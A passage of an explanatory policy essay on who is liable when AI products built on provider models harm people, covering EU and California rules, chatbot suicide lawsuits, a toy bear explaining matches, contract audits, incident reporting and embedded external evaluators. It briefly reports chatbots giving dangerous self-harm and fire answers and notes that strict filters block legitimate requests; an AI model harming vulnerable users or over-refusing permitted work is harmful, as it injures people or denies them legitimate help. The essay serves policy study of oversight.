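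The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives model providers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, assess their most powerful models before release, use outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. They must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. That list doesn't cover a teddy bear that explains matches. The incident rules also cover deaths and serious injuries, so the student's injury might qualify. But the provider can report the injury only if it finds out, and the tutoring firm may be the only company that knows.

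EU product law could matter more in such a case. A new directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from December 9, 2026. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The maker of a defective component can be one of these companies. A model that a product reaches through an API may well count as a component, but courts haven't yet had a chance to decide.

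This rule avoids the problem in the table of 34 preventable failures. The student doesn't have to prove what percentage of his injury each company caused, only that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him. Proving the defect could still be difficult, because one bad answer from a system that usually gives good ones may not be enough.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance (Fortune, 2026).

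The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

Whoever is right, the case exposes a weakness in laws that make a company's own floors legally binding. If a floor is vague, it is hard to tell whether the company has broken it. A useful floor would specify the test, the safeguards and the company that must keep each safeguard running. Otherwise, a provider could meet its published floor with a classifier that its cloud partner doesn't use.

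### Chatbot injuries in court

American courts have considered whether companies further up the supply chain can be liable. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its chatbots heavily, killed himself. She also sued Google, arguing that it had contributed to the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including product liability claims. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and accepted that Google could plausibly be liable as a component maker.

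The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible. The ruling shows only that a lawsuit against an upstream company can survive a motion to dismiss. Google also had much closer ties to Character.AI than a typical API provider has to its customers, because Character.AI's founders had developed related technology at Google and later returned there.

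A provider may also argue that the user is responsible for a failure. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its formal response, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT, citing terms that forbid minors from using it without a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards.

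That argument is weak as a general defence when a floor fails. A provider that sets a floor for conversations about suicide expects people in crisis to use its product and tests how it responds when users press for harmful answers, so it can't fairly call the same behaviour unforeseeable after someone is injured. Its terms of use are a more persuasive defence when a criminal deliberately defeats a classifier than when the user is a distressed teenager.

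### Does dividing the duties work?

The argument for dividing duties is that only OpenAI can retrain the model, but it can't see the finished bear, which FoloToy can test. If the law made OpenAI solely responsible, toy makers would have little reason to test their products. If it made FoloToy solely responsible, a small company would have to find and fix the weaknesses of a model it didn't build.

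The argument against dividing responsibility on paper is that it gives each company someone else to blame. This is most likely where more than one company can act, as with instructions about self-harm, and less likely where only one can. For example, only the provider can secure its model's weights, and only a toy's maker can decide that the toy is suitable for three-year-olds.

Making every company fully liable can make small customers unprofitable to serve. Suppose a provider earns $300 a year from a small tutoring firm and faces a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of having to pay $10 million for harm caused by the firm's product. The expected cost is $500 a year, so the provider can expect to lose money on the customer. It could charge more, require insurance, add strict filters or refuse small customers. Strict filters would block more legitimate requests, which would bring back the original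 conflict between floors, and refusing small customers would shut out careful developers along with careless ones.

A reasonable compromise is to make the provider answer for what its model does with the default safeguards in place, and the developer answer for what it switches off, adds or knows about its users. The provider would be mainly responsible in the algebra case, because the firm did nothing unusual and the default was inadequate. FoloToy sold a general-purpose model to children, so it would be mainly responsible for the teddy bear. The injured person should still be able to claim from either company, since a small developer may not be able to pay.

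### Contracts, minimum safeguards and incident reports

Contracts can put much of this compromise into effect. A provider could require any developer whose product is for children to test it before sale, share the results and name a person who will respond to complaints. If a product fails in 1% of conversations, a test of 300 conversations would find at least one failure about 95% of the time. If it fails in 0.1%, the same test would find a failure only about 26% of the time. An audit of this size is therefore good at catching a product like Kumma but not at proving that a product is safe.

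The developer should repeat the audit whenever the model changes. FoloToy's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 seems to have helped, but a new model can also undo an old fix. The provider often decides when to retire the previous version, so it should give developers enough notice to rerun their tests.

Audits miss developers that hide their purpose or buy access through somebody else. Minimum safeguards for all API users, such as the default instructions on suicide proposed earlier, can cover these developers if the safeguards also apply to resellers and cloud platforms. The more a floor depends on facts that only the developer knows, the less a universal minimum can do. For example, a toy needs stricter rules about matches than a camping guide does.

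Incident reports help the provider spot failures that are too rare for any one developer to notice as a pattern. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, and 50 developers each handle 2,000 conversations a month. Each developer sees one such answer every five months on average, and might dismiss it as a fluke. If all 50 report to the provider, it receives about ten reports a month and can look for a common cause.

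The provider must also report problems to developers. When it learns that a talking bear has a problem with long conversations, it should warn other companies that make talking toys. Firms may be reluctant to report faults if they expect to be suspended, so a provider could promise not to cut off a developer that reports promptly and fixes the fault. It would still have to suspend one that ignored a serious danger.

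### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't check most of these arrangements from published scores. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to bring independent evaluators into their offices, which is useful for checking system-level floors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. A tester who receives only the finished model can't check this.

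Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help attackers or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

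OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms of the arrangements vary.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
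| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access to selected models and training records | OpenAI can request redactions, and employees' remarks need its confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

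Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. If OpenAI declines a request for more access, Transluce will report that publicly. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body overseeing the company will see what the public can't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain its working conditions as essential.

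Critics doubt that this is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An auditor with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority.

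Company control over what evaluators publish is already a practical problem. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control because they worried about trade secrets. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's November report on how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The pace of research is commercially sensitive, so a report on classifiers might have less redacted. But readers had to rely on METR's judgement, which makes its independence more important.

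The evaluators don't take over the company's responsibility. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This is right, because an evaluator that can't stop a release shouldn't become another party for the company to blame.

The current programmes also mainly cover the start of the chain. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they probably wouldn't have found Kumma. EconoTimes reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators who test only the model behind an agent may miss the effect of the software around it. The programmes' evaluators could sample API products, with suitable privacy protections, and check how many of those meant for children lack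 child safeguards. For cloud platforms and resellers, the provider would have to write the evaluators' access into its contracts.
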